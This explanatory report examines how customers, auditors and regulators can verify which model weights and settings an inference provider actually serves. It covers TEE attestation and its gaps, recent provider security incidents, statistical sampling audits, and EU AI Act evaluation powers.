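Many hosts don't have GPUs with a confidential computing mode. They can still run a small trusted program in a protected virtual machine on the CPU, send the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary GPU, and have the trusted program check the results. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* traces this approach to Slalom, a 2019 system by Tramèr and Boneh.

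Slalom relies on Freivalds' random-vector check, which saves the most work on large matrices. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million, roughly 1,400 times fewer. A CPU can therefore check a much faster GPU's matrix products. The CPU must also compute everything except the matrix multiplications, such as the softmax.

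This division worked well for older neural networks but works poorly for language models. Their attention layers score every token in the prompt against the others, so a 6,000-token prompt produces a table of 36 million scores. Llama 3 8B computes 1,024 such tables, and in a design like Slalom's the GPU would send all of them to the CPU for the softmax. The CPU and GPU would spend much of their time waiting for each other.

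*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriAttn, a system that runs the whole attention calculation, including the softmax, on the GPU. The protected CPU only prepares the inputs and checks the results, using tests adapted to rounded numbers. It checks one part of the work while the GPU computes the next. During long answers, however, when the model's stored results for earlier tokens no longer fit in the GPU's memory, the CPU computes part of the attention instead of sending the data back and forth.

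The researchers tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on an Intel TDX machine. With 6,000-token prompts, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as the older division of work, and 3.1 to 5.2 times as fast as running everything on the protected CPU. With 10,000-token answers, it took a fifth to a quarter as long per token as the older division of work. It was about a hundred times faster than zkLLM, one of the cryptographic proof systems. These comparisons are with other ways of checking the work, so they don't measure how much slower VeriAttn would be than an unprotected GPU.

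An auditor checks a hybrid endpoint with the same procedure, except that there is no GPU report. The evidence about the GPU comes from the verification code in the CPU's measurement, so reading that code is more important. The weights are also exposed on the ordinary GPU, since VeriAttn isn't designed to hide them. This doesn't matter for a small company that hosts open-weight models, but a developer that wants a third party to host its closed weights would need protected GPUs.

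## What hardware attestation does not prove

An auditor who completes the seven checks knows that a genuine protected machine loaded certain files. To learn which model customers are using, someone must also establish what the files are, whether anything outside them changes the answers, and whether customers' requests reach that machine. The signature also proves little if someone has extracted the signing key.

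### What a hash stands for

A hash reveals nothing about what a file does, so somebody has to publish the expected value and explain what it represents.

Sometimes only the provider can explain what the attested software does. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, added attested hardware to its Model Vault service in September 2026. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Intel's Trust Authority holds the expected hashes and checks each machine against them when it starts. Intel can therefore confirm that a machine matches the approved configuration, but Cohere is one of the companies that approve it. Cohere plans to open the source code of its serving software, but until it does, customers must rely on the company's own account of what the approved software does.

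Open source code helps only if outsiders can build the same file from it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that Google builds the firmware for its protected virtual machines from its own version of an open-source project, using proprietary tools. Nobody outside Google can reproduce the firmware's hash, so an auditor of an endpoint on Google Cloud can rebuild the layers above the firmware but has to trust the firmware itself. dstack, open-source software that several sellers of attested endpoints use, is easier to check because its developers designed its system image to be reproducible, according to zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack*.

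Attestation may also fail to show that the weights came from the model's developer. Some developers now sign their weight files, which lets anyone confirm who published them, but the signature covers the full-precision file. Many people run a smaller quantized file that a third party made from it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) studies such files in GGUF, the format that Ollama and llama.cpp use. If an attested endpoint loads one of these files, the attestation report contains the hash of a file that the developer never signed. To link that file to the signed one, an auditor has to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same bytes.

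Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of these, 198 contained weights, and none of the 198 had a record of everything an outsider would need. In 148 of them, the source weights and any calibration statistics were available, and only the record of the software environment was missing.

Two honest people can run the same quantization program on the same file and publish files with different hashes, because their processors may round differently. Some processors can combine a multiplication and an addition and round once, while others round after each operation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.61. The product is 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61, so rounding after each operation gives 0. Rounding only once gives −0.0012. Quantization programs store weights in small blocks, try many scale factors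 for each block and keep the best one. A tiny rounding difference can change which scale the program keeps, and with it the stored weights.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories whose descriptions named the software release. They matched only one file using the descriptions alone, but matched seven on ordinary x86 computers after supplying two missing details: whether the program combined its arithmetic operations, and which precision the publisher had chosen for each tensor. They never found the settings used for the eighth, which came from an older release. Most of these files can therefore be reproduced, but their publishers leave out details an auditor would need.

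A signature on the quantized file identifies who made it but doesn't prove that they quantized the model faithfully, because a dishonest quantizer can sign an altered file. An auditor also can't safely rebuild the file approximately and accept a small difference. Liu and Tsai's statistical comparison caught random tampering once it affected more than about 0.2% of the weights, but it missed an edit aimed at one part of the model.

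Liu and Tsai recommend that publishers sign a list of the exact inputs and build settings. Turning off the combined arithmetic made the two kinds of computer they tested agree, and in one test it raised perplexity by 0.06%, which could be due to chance. Publishers also have to supply the importance matrix. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched the published values, and using it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. An endpoint needs none of this if it loads the developer's own files, as the Berkeley prototype does.

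### What the measurement leaves out

*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a review by the security company Trail of Bits of the system Meta uses to process some WhatsApp requests in TEEs. The reviewers found 28 issues, eight of them severe. One was that the system read configuration files after the processor had taken the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those files to load other code at start-up, and customers would still have seen the expected hash. Trail of Bits concludes that a TEE should never trust data outside its measurement.

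The same question applies to everything else that affects an answer.

| What affects the answer | When the report misses it | How a design can include it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files and launch options | The machine reads them after the measurement | The machine hashes them into its register before using them |
| System prompt | A gateway adds it before the request arrives | The TEE signs a hash of the whole prompt that the model received |
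| Temperature and other decoding settings | A gateway or the server fills in values that the customer left out | The TEE signs the values it used |
| Routing | A gateway outside the TEE chooses the server | The gateway runs in a TEE too, and checks the report of each model server |
| Software updates | The customer checked an earlier version | The customer checks every connection against a public list of versions |

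Attestation may or may not cover system prompts and decoding settings. If the provider stores them in the attested disk image, a customer can read them along with the rest of the software. If a reseller's gateway adds them to each request, the attested server processes them as if the customer had sent them.

Guan's signing scheme can expose such changes. The customer chooses which fields of the request the signature must cover, including fields the customer left empty. If the customer sends no temperature and the gateway inserts 0.3, the hash of the request that reached the server no longer matches the hash the customer computes. When a change is legitimate, the gateway signs a receipt that links the request it received to the one it passed on. The server can also sign a hash of the final request, with all the defaults filled in. A dishonest signer can still sign a false receipt, so receipts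 are most useful when the signing software runs in a TEE and the customer can read its code.

A report on a gateway is easy to mistake for a report on the model behind it. Phala, which sells attested computing, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among its models. Its *OpenAI: GPT-5.5* page offers a report on the gateway, which runs on an Intel TDX machine, and a receipt for each request. The gateway report can show which program forwarded the request, but not which weights produced the answer. Showing that would take a report from the machine that runs the model and a published hash of GPT-5.5's weights to compare it with.

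For models that Phala hosts itself, Phala's *Private Inference* describes attestation of both the gateway and the model server. The gateway's report contains the key for the customer's connection, and the model server's report contains the key for the gateway's connection. A customer who checks both reports knows which program received the prompt and which program ran the model.

Even a gateway that only passes on encrypted text can have a security flaw. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes one at Venice, a company that resells attested inference. The customer's prompt travelled encrypted, but the key for encrypting the answer travelled outside that protection, and Venice's server rewrote it. An insider could have substituted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the code since March, including Miller's own, had missed the flaw.

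### After an update

The measured hash changes whenever a provider patches its software. A customer who accepts only one fixed hash will refuse honest updates, but accepting whatever hash the provider lists that day means trusting the provider again. Miller describes a middle course in which public logs keep the reports and code changes, so anyone can work out later what ran on a given day. Somebody still has to read the changes, as teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI's attested service, has done for every version of NEAR AI's software since July 2026, several dozen in all.

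Attestation reports lose their value quickly. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes how an attacker used a flaw in a management API to alter some customers' protected machines, adding a script that ran before the customer's software started. Phala found and fixed the flaw on 1 June. A report collected in May would not have shown the change.

### Requests that go somewhere else

An attestation report covers only one server, so a routing mistake can send requests to servers that haven't been attested. Novita, which hosts open-weight models, admitted in November 2026 that a configuration error had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's official API. The error lasted from 28 May to 11 November, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts*. Those customers presumably got a genuine MiniMax model, but on servers they hadn't chosen.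 An auditor who inspected Novita's machines during those months could have found nothing wrong with them.

An attested provider can also leave a server unprotected. Phala runs only TEE-based inference, but Miller reports that the server an attacker breached that autumn was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The server handled requests for a DeepSeek model sent through the gateway OpenRouter. According to ENTER.CO, Phala dated the breach to 21 and 22 October and said it may have lasted until 8 November.

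The security company Dragos discovered the breach by sending two million test prompts through OpenRouter, each containing a tracking link or a fake credential, and watching for anyone who used them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the gateway had removed three providers. Miller and ENTER.CO disagree about which three, though both include Phala. OpenRouter is now checking network paths for providers that forward requests to third parties, and it plans to repeat Dragos's tests regularly. Such tests can expose a leak at a provider that offers no attestation, but only if someone uses the leaked data.

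The remedy in the previous section requires the customer's software to check a report on every connection. Customers who buy through a gateway connect to the gateway, so it has to check the provider's reports for them or pass the reports on. It can also be unclear how often anyone checks. Cohere told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner writes that it isn't entirely clear whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts. If it happens only at start-up, the customer has no evidence that a particular request went to that machine.

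### The right model can still be a bad one

Attestation identifies the model file an endpoint loaded, but it doesn't show that the file is sound. If an attested endpoint loaded one of the official Ollama files that Patodiya found unable to write code, its report would contain the published hash and every check would pass. Liu and Tsai point out that if the full-precision weights are malicious, even an honest quantization produces a malicious file, and an auditor who rebuilds it gets a perfect match.

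The serving software can be faulty too. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an attacker who used a vulnerability in the serving program SGLang to run code inside one of the company's servers. On 8 November the attacker could have observed requests on that server, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI says confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a flaw in the software inside the protected environment. The company fixed the flaw on all its servers.

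The hardware had reported the software correctly. NEAR AI publishes its configuration files, and Miller found that they had never set the password that should protect SGLang's administrative functions. teemoon's reviewers had noticed the missing password in August but missed the two other weaknesses that the attacker combined with it. NEAR AI's report describes a loss of privacy and mentions no altered answers. In principle, though, an attacker who can run code inside the machine could also change the weights in memory without changing the start-up measurement.

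Open code is therefore useful only if competent people examine it. Miller writes that zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack is the only professional audit of the software beneath Phala, NEAR AI and Venice. He also writes that he knows of no private inference provider with a bug bounty covering such software. To find out whether the model works, an auditor has to test its answers or rely on an evaluation tied to the same weights, such as the one Schnabl and colleagues designed.

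### Trusting the chip and the building

If the chip maker certified a false signing key or lost control of its own, the signatures on attestation reports would prove nothing. The reports' reliability also depends on who controls the building that houses the hardware.

In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a running server could defeat the protections of current server processors, including those with Intel TDX, and recover secret keys. With the right key, an attacker can sign a report that contains any measurement, and an auditor can't detect this from the report. The same problem affects a scheme from OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, that keeps a model's weights encrypted until a machine proves that it meets the developer's conditions. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Help Net Security, 2026) notes that a signature made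 with an extracted key looks the same as one from an authorised machine. OPAQUE points users to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

Sellers of attested services played down the danger to their customers. On the day of the disclosure, Phala (2025) stated that its cloud customers remained fully protected and needed to do nothing. It also conceded that attestation alone doesn't prove where a workload runs, which a customer must know to judge who could physically access the server. *Wiretap and battering ram risks*, an article about related attacks by the security company Hacken, describes how three platforms reacted. Phala abandoned Intel's older SGX technology for TDX and NVIDIA's GPU protection, although the October attack also affected TDX. Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on TEEs, stopped admitting new machines, allowed only listed ones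 and replaced its keys. Oasis, another blockchain, said its additional safeguards had left it unaffected.

The risk of a physical attack depends on who holds the servers. A provider that rents protected machines from a large cloud company would need help from that company's staff to attack them, but a provider that owns its servers already has physical access, and it is the party being audited. The attack takes expertise and would make little sense as a way to save money on a few thousand requests. But an extracted key can sign reports for any number of unprotected machines until the chip maker revokes it, so the cost per request falls as the provider serves more requests from those machines.

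The available remedy is evidence of where the machine is. The forum post on TEEs describes "Proof of Cloud", in which witnesses vouch that a protected machine belongs to a known cloud operator, even if the operator doesn't say so itself. The post also reports that Google Cloud's attestation carried no real endorsement from Google as the operator for TDX or SEV-SNP machines. Proof of Cloud narrows down who could have tampered with a machine, but the customer must trust the cloud operator and the witnesses.

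That seems a reasonable trade-off for ordinary purchases, but inspections between rival governments are harder. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways of governing AI systems in use, including attested inference, and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that operates the servers.

### Who offers it in late 2026

Ansari also reviewed the documentation of four major commercial services as it stood on 22 May 2026. None of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock) offered attested inference through its model API. Google and Amazon rent out protected virtual machines for customers' own software, but customers who called Gemini through Vertex AI, or any model through Bedrock, got no attestation report. Ansari estimates that attested inference is two to three years from general use and attributes the delay to vendors' product decisions, since the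 hardware is already in production.

On 25 November OpenAI announced that a small group of business customers was testing Private Inference, which processes prompts in what the company calls "attested confidential environments", according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*. OpenAI has given no date for a wider launch, according to a report on the Russian site iXBT, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). Anthropic has published a paper on confidential inference, as Miller notes. The enterprise product that it opened for beta testing this autumn monitors for misuse while letting companies keep their own data, but it doesn't identify the model.

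Some of the largest attested systems run behind their companies' own consumer products, so they don't help a customer who wants to check a model API. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported in late 2025 that Apple, Google and Meta all had attested systems in production. Apple's handles Siri's cloud requests, and Meta's includes the WhatsApp system that Trail of Bits reviewed. The post added that users still have to trust the hardware maker, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse.

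A customer who wants an attested endpoint now has to go to a smaller company. Cohere offers one on dedicated servers for its own models, at no extra charge. Phala, NEAR AI, Privatemode, Tinfoil and Chutes sell access mainly to open-weight models. Tinfoil advertises a separate protected GPU for each model. Agar, in *Private AI inference*, describes Chutes' encrypted connection as optional and limited to eligible workloads, so a customer would need to check whether it applies to a particular endpoint. GitLab (2026) also announced in August that customers who run its coding assistant on their own servers could choose Privatemode as the model provider.

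Miller estimates that attested providers carry at most 0.5%, or about 125 billion, of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processes each day. Phala alone received 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter until that traffic stopped on 11 November.

These companies sell attestation mainly as a privacy feature. A customer worried about privacy needs to know that the software inside the TEE won't store or leak the prompt, but it hardly matters which weights the software runs. An endpoint can meet that need without measuring its weights, so an auditor should ask each seller whether its reports include a hash of the weights, and whose published file that hash matches.

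Sellers also use different report formats, so the customer may need separate checking software for each. Phala offers a single verifier for its own endpoints and those of six other sellers. OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE in August, an open format for recording what software ran and under which policies, developed with AMD, Intel and others. TRACE could make reports from different sellers comparable, but the press release doesn't show that model providers have adopted it.

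Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences for hosted models and found that every hardware or cryptographic protection against the provider needs the provider's cooperation to work. None of the seven groups of standards and regulations they reviewed covers service integrity, as they define it, from the customer's side. A provider that declines to offer attestation currently breaks none of these rules.

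## Choosing which access to ask for

Attestation can support more claims than any other kind of evidence, but few providers offer it and many audits don't need it. An auditor should first consider which claim needs checking and how hard the provider might try to cheat. The last column of the table uses the three kinds of provider from the opening section: careless, cost-cutting and evasive.

| Access | Claimed weights | Stated precision | Agreed settings, no hidden prompt | Same model as before | Every request | Correct bill | Cooperation needed | Works against |
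|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, with reference weights | Yes, except close relatives | Sometimes | Flags a difference, not its cause | Yes | Sample only | Visible tokens | None | Careless and cost-cutting; evasive if it can't spot the prompts |
| Text, without reference weights | For resellers only | No | Flags a difference, not its cause | Yes | Sample only | No | None | Careless and cost-cutting |
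| Log probabilities | Crude swaps, if the auditor has the weights | Unreliable | Hidden prompt only, cause unclear | Yes, very cheaply | Sample only | No | Provider returns them | Careless and cost-cutting |
| Shared seed or fingerprint | Yes | Yes | Seed: both; fingerprint: prompt only | Yes | Every answer replayed | Visible tokens | Provider accepts seeds or sends fingerprints | Careless and cost-cutting; evasive if ordinary traffic has seeds too |
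| Attestation | Yes, if someone can explain the hash | Yes, if the report covers launch options | Yes, if the TEE signs them | Yes, exactly | Yes, if customers check every connection | Yes, if attested code counts tokens | Protected hardware and readable software | All, unless the provider can attack its own chips |

Most text tests are affected by the decoding settings as well as the weights, but some are designed not to be affected by the temperature. Zhang and colleagues' IRIS audit estimated that 4% of the traffic had gone to a substitute when they ran it on a genuine model at a different temperature, compared with 53% for a swap to another model.

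Which billing checks are possible depends on what the customer can see. Anyone with the model's tokenizer can count the tokens in the returned text. But Zhou and colleagues report that hidden reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one, so this count may cover less than a tenth of the billed tokens. They describe a scheme called CoIn for checking the rest. The provider builds a hash tree from fingerprints of the hidden tokens, and the customer checks the total against it. CoIn's developers report detection rates of up to 94.7%. However, the scheme only works if the provider runs it, and it can't show that the claimed model wrote the hidden tokens.

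The last column assumes that the provider has already agreed to what the previous column requires. Ansari makes the same point about governance in general, finding that fifteen of the twenty mechanisms he reviewed have a commercial basis in production but rating them as ready only where the company running the model cooperates. A reseller that passes off a small model as GPT-5 won't install attested hardware. A refusal is still only weak evidence of dishonesty, since the largest API services don't offer attestation either.

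Cryptographic proofs have no row because no host could yet afford to prove every answer from a large model.

### How many checks

Suppose a fraction *r* of responses is wrong, and the auditor has a perfect check, which recognises every wrong response and never flags a right one. One check misses with probability 1 − *r*, and *n* independent checks all miss with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one wrong response is therefore

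1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong response, the auditor needs *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*) random checks, rounded up, where *r* is the fraction of responses that are wrong. That is 59 checks if 5% of responses are wrong and 299 if 1% are. For small *r* it is about 3/*r*. An auditor who finds nothing wrong in 299 random checks can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of responses are wrong.

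If an imperfect check recognises only a share *q* of the wrong responses, *r* in the formula becomes *rq*, so a check that recognises half of them needs about twice as many attempts. False alarms do more damage. If the check flags a share *α* of right responses, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ. With *α* at 1% and 299 checks, an honest provider has a 95% chance of being flagged at least once, the same chance that a perfect check has of catching a provider that diverts 1% of requests. Zhang and colleagues show that an auditor who wants to accuse a provider based on one flagged response must keep *α* below the acceptable false-alarm rate divided by *n*, which is about 1 in 6,000 for a 5% rate and 299 checks.

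Few checks are that reliable, so the auditor usually has to count flags. For example, a check might flag half of the responses from the wrong model and 1% of those from the right one. Over 380 checks, an honest provider would get 3.8 flags on average, and a provider that diverts 5% of requests to another model would get 13.1. An auditor who accuses at eight flags or more would accuse the honest provider 4% of the time and catch the dishonest one 95% of the time.

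| The check | Needed if 5% of responses are wrong | Needed if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 59 | 299 |
| Recognises half of the wrong responses, no false alarms | 119 | 598 |
| Recognises a tenth, no false alarms | 598 | 2,995 |
| Recognises half, flags 1% of right responses | About 380 | About 5,500 |

In the first three rows, detecting a diversion five times smaller takes about five times as many checks. In the last row it takes more than fourteen times as many, because the few extra flags are hard to distinguish from random variation in the number of false ones.

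In IRIS, Zhang and colleagues needed about 64 queries to reach an AUC of 0.95 for the median pair of commercial models when the provider diverted 5% of requests, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. A perfect check would need a similar number for 95% confidence (59, 29, 14 and 6), though an AUC of 0.95 and 95% confidence are different targets. But the audit described earlier, which fixed its false-alarm rate in advance, used 80 queries at a 30% diversion, where a perfect check would need nine.

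These numbers assume that the provider treats audited requests like any others, because *r* in the formula is the share of *audited* responses that are wrong. If a provider diverts 5% of its traffic but recognises nine audit requests in ten and answers those with the advertised model, *r* drops to 0.5% and the 59 checks become 598. If it recognises all of them, *r* is zero and no number of checks will detect the diversion. With "sticky" routing, which keeps sending an account's requests to the same model, 59 requests from one account amount to a single check.

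The best protection is to choose which responses to check after they have arrived. This rules out tests that need special prompts, such as IRIS's random strings, but replay and surprisal scoring work on almost any answer that is long enough.

### A researcher using an open-weight model through a reseller

Suppose a researcher is collecting 20,000 answers, averaging 300 tokens each, from an 8-billion-parameter model served by a reseller. The study depends on the model's weights, precision and temperature. At worst, the reseller is probably careless or trying to save money, and it has little reason to watch for one academic's tests.

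The researcher should first ask whether the host supports seeds, as hosts that run vLLM do. If so, they set a seed on every request, save the answers and replay them all on a rented GPU. This checks the study's own requests, so the reseller has no special requests to recognise and the researcher has no sample size to choose. Schnabl and colleagues' price for generating text with a model of this size was $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, or $7.20 for 6 million. Replay is three to five times as fast, so it should cost about $2. The researcher should replay the first few hundred answers before paying for the rest.

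Without seeds, the researcher can score 200 of the saved answers by their surprisal, as API-TAIL does. A separate audit of that kind costs under 16 cents in API charges, while scoring the saved answers takes only GPU time. The researcher would have to set the threshold with honest runs on their own prompts, because the published thresholds came from other prompts. A pass would make a swap to an unrelated model unlikely. It would be weaker evidence against a swap to an 8-bit copy or the previous release, and the paper should mention this.

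Researchers often check a host by reproducing a published benchmark score, which is much weaker evidence. Cai and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%. On GPQA, a test of hard science questions, the copy scored higher, with 33.2% against the original's 29.6%. Benchmarks can expose some damage. On a mathematics test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 20.4% and its 8-bit copy scored 15.2%. But a researcher can't know in advance which benchmark will reveal a difference.

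If the model is too large for the researcher to run, they can compare the reseller's API with the developer's. For this, IRIS needs about 80 short queries to the reseller and a larger set of reference samples.

### A company that needs evidence for every response

A bank that uses a model to help decide on loans may later have to show which model wrote a particular answer, and sampling can't show that. If the bank receives a million answers a month and 299 random checks find nothing wrong, up to 10,000 answers could still have come from another model, and the bank wouldn't know which.

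Replaying every answer comes closer, and takes a fifth to a third of the compute needed to generate the answers. But shorter answers provide less evidence. A one-word recommendation contains only a token or two, and the auditor's copy would often pick the same tokens whichever model wrote the answer.

So the bank should ask for attestation, with a signature from the TEE on each answer. Its software has to refuse any connection without a valid report and any answer without a signature. For each answer, the bank should keep the signed record, the report, the certificates and that day's revocation list, because a court may want to check the signature years later. It also needs a copy of the source code behind each measurement it has accepted.

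The direct cost is modest. Zhou and colleagues cite a benchmark of NVIDIA's H100 in which protected mode reduced throughput by less than 7% for most queries and by almost nothing for large models and long texts. If the provider passed on a 7% loss, a bank that spends $10,000 a month would pay at most about $750 more. The less tuned Google Cloud server described earlier lost up to 17.5%, which would add up to about $2,100.

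The choice of model may matter more than the money. None of the four large services in Ansari's review attested its model API, so a bank that insists on evidence for every answer may have to replace its preferred closed model with an open-weight model or one from a smaller developer. It could also run an open-weight model itself on rented protected GPUs, and would then need to trust only the cloud company and the chip makers.

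### A regulator checking a closed model

An ordinary customer has almost no way to tell whether a closed model is still the one evaluators tested, but a regulator with legal powers can ask for the weights.

In the European Union these powers belong to the Commission and its AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to assess whether the developer complies with the AI Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Each request has to state its legal basis, reasons, deadline and the fines for refusing. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation,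 and the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal testing before requesting access.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) makes clear how far "technical means" can go. Access may include:

- the API and the developer's internal versions of the model;
- source code and model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
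- the means to inspect and modify the system's state while the model runs.

The Commission's access can extend to every level that the developer's own employees have. It can set minimum speeds and require the developer to switch off logging that would track the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The Commission's enforcement powers began earlier, on 2 August. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

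The AI Office has started with formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the questions concerned security and the monitoring of models already on the market. If the answers fall short, the next step is an Article 92 evaluation, according to Mondaq. The AI Office is also preparing a workshop on embedded evaluations, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks experts for it.

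Neither ground in Article 92 gives the Commission a general right to check a model's identity. The Commission would have to connect a change of model to compliance or to systemic risk. One plausible argument is that the Act requires adversarial testing of the riskiest models, and a developer that tests one set of weights and serves another hasn't tested what the public uses. Ansari points out that the Act presumes systemic risk when the computation used in training passes a threshold, which doesn't depend on how the model later runs. Article 92 also gives access to the Commission, not to customers, so customers gain no right to verify anything themselves.

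A regulator could put these powers to use as follows.

1. During the evaluation, record the hash of the weights, the precision, the system prompt and the decoding settings, and arrange to keep or revisit that exact copy.
2. After release, track the public API for changes from ordinary customer accounts.
3. Whenever the tracking shows a change, and at random times as well, buy about 300 answers through many ordinary accounts and replay them on the evaluated weights.
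4. If the answers don't match, ask the developer for an explanation and then for access to the production servers.

Step 3 requires ordinary accounts because access opened specially for the Commission shows only what the developer serves to the Commission. Switching off the logs hides the evaluators' prompts, but the developer still knows who is sending them. An evasive developer could serve the evaluated model only on that connection, and *r* in the formula would be zero.

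Three hundred answers of 500 tokens would cost $7.50 even at $50 per million tokens. Running the model costs more. Moonshot's test sequence for its large K2.6 model took 240 GPU-hours, or $720 if a GPU rents for $3 an hour, though replaying 300 answers should take much less. Most of the expense would probably go on staff and on a secure place to hold weights worth billions. The regulator could avoid holding the weights by relying on attested evaluation and attested serving, but a power to request access to existing servers may not let it make a developer install new ones.

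The regulator would still have to interpret any mismatch, because developers often change their software and system prompts. It has to decide in advance which changes require a new evaluation, or it will spend its time investigating routine updates.

### Combining methods

The regulator's plan combines a cheap test with an expensive one, and the same approach suits anyone who monitors many endpoints. A company could track 100 endpoints that serve open-weight models and return log probabilities every hour for just under $300 a year. At the rate Chauvin and colleagues observed in the field, 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, it would get about 86 alarms. Following each alarm with a 16-cent text audit would add $14. Running model equality testing every hour on all 100 endpoints would cost about $290,000 a year.

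Because tracking can miss problems, the company should begin with a full audit of each endpoint and run a few more at random times, whether or not there has been an alarm.

Requiring a follow-up test with fresh samples to confirm the first result also reduces false accusations. If each test wrongly flags an honest endpoint 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both do so 0.25% of the time. But this lowers the chance of detecting a real substitution. If the tests have 90% and 80% power, both detect it 72% of the time. The second test should use enough samples to have high power against the substitution that most concerns the auditor.

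Sampling is also useful on an attested endpoint, because the attestation report can be valid even when the answers are wrong. This can happen if someone has extracted the signing key, the serving software has a bug, or a gateway sends some requests elsewhere. Replaying 59 answers chosen at random from ordinary traffic would have about a 95% chance of catching a fault that affected 5% of answers, provided the replay rarely errs.

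Attestation also makes the replay more accurate. An attested endpoint identifies its hardware and software, so the auditor can replay on the same setup and set a tighter threshold. Some failures would still go undetected, such as Novita's routing error, which only a check of the connection could have exposed.

The support for these combinations comes from reasoning and from tests of the separate parts. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of hosted models and found none that evaluated how protections at different layers of a service work together.

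### Whether only hardware suffices

Cai and colleagues concluded in their revised paper that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable" and that trusted hardware makes up for their shortcomings. Other researchers keep developing audits that need no cooperation from the provider. Zhang and colleagues present one such audit, IRIS, partly as an answer to Cai and colleagues, who treat small diversions as a reason to fall back on trusted hardware. Zhang and colleagues argue that such diversions are often detectable at a reasonable cost.

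Their experiments measure different things, though their results seem to conflict. When 20% of requests went to an 8-bit copy of the same model, the Berkeley team's text test did no better than chance. When 20% went to a different size of Qwen3 model, IRIS reached an AUC of 0.902 with 8 queries and 0.995 with 32. The rank test scored 0.575 and 0.631 on the same answers. The results differ mostly because an 8-bit copy resembles the claimed model more closely than a different size of Qwen3 does. IRIS supports this reading, since its reported power leaves out the 54 pairs of models whose fingerprints were hard to tell apart.

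The Berkeley position is therefore strong when the substitute is a close copy, the provider is evasive, or the customer needs proof for each answer. But "fundamentally unreliable" is too strong for crude swaps. IRIS's power fell only from 0.85 to 0.78 when the substitute was missing from its library. The Berkeley experiments also predate API-TAIL and IRIS, which were designed for partial substitution.

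Trusted hardware depends on providers adopting it, which Cai and colleagues called the primary barrier in the first version of their paper. Zhou and colleagues counted 20 defences against a dishonest provider and found that customers can deploy only six without the provider's help. Five of those disguise the customer's prompts, and only the sixth, model equality testing, checks the model. The count omits the rank test, B3IT and IRIS, which also work on samples. The best-documented cheating so far was by unofficial resellers, which had no reason to let anyone inspect their servers, and a text-only fingerprint exposed it.
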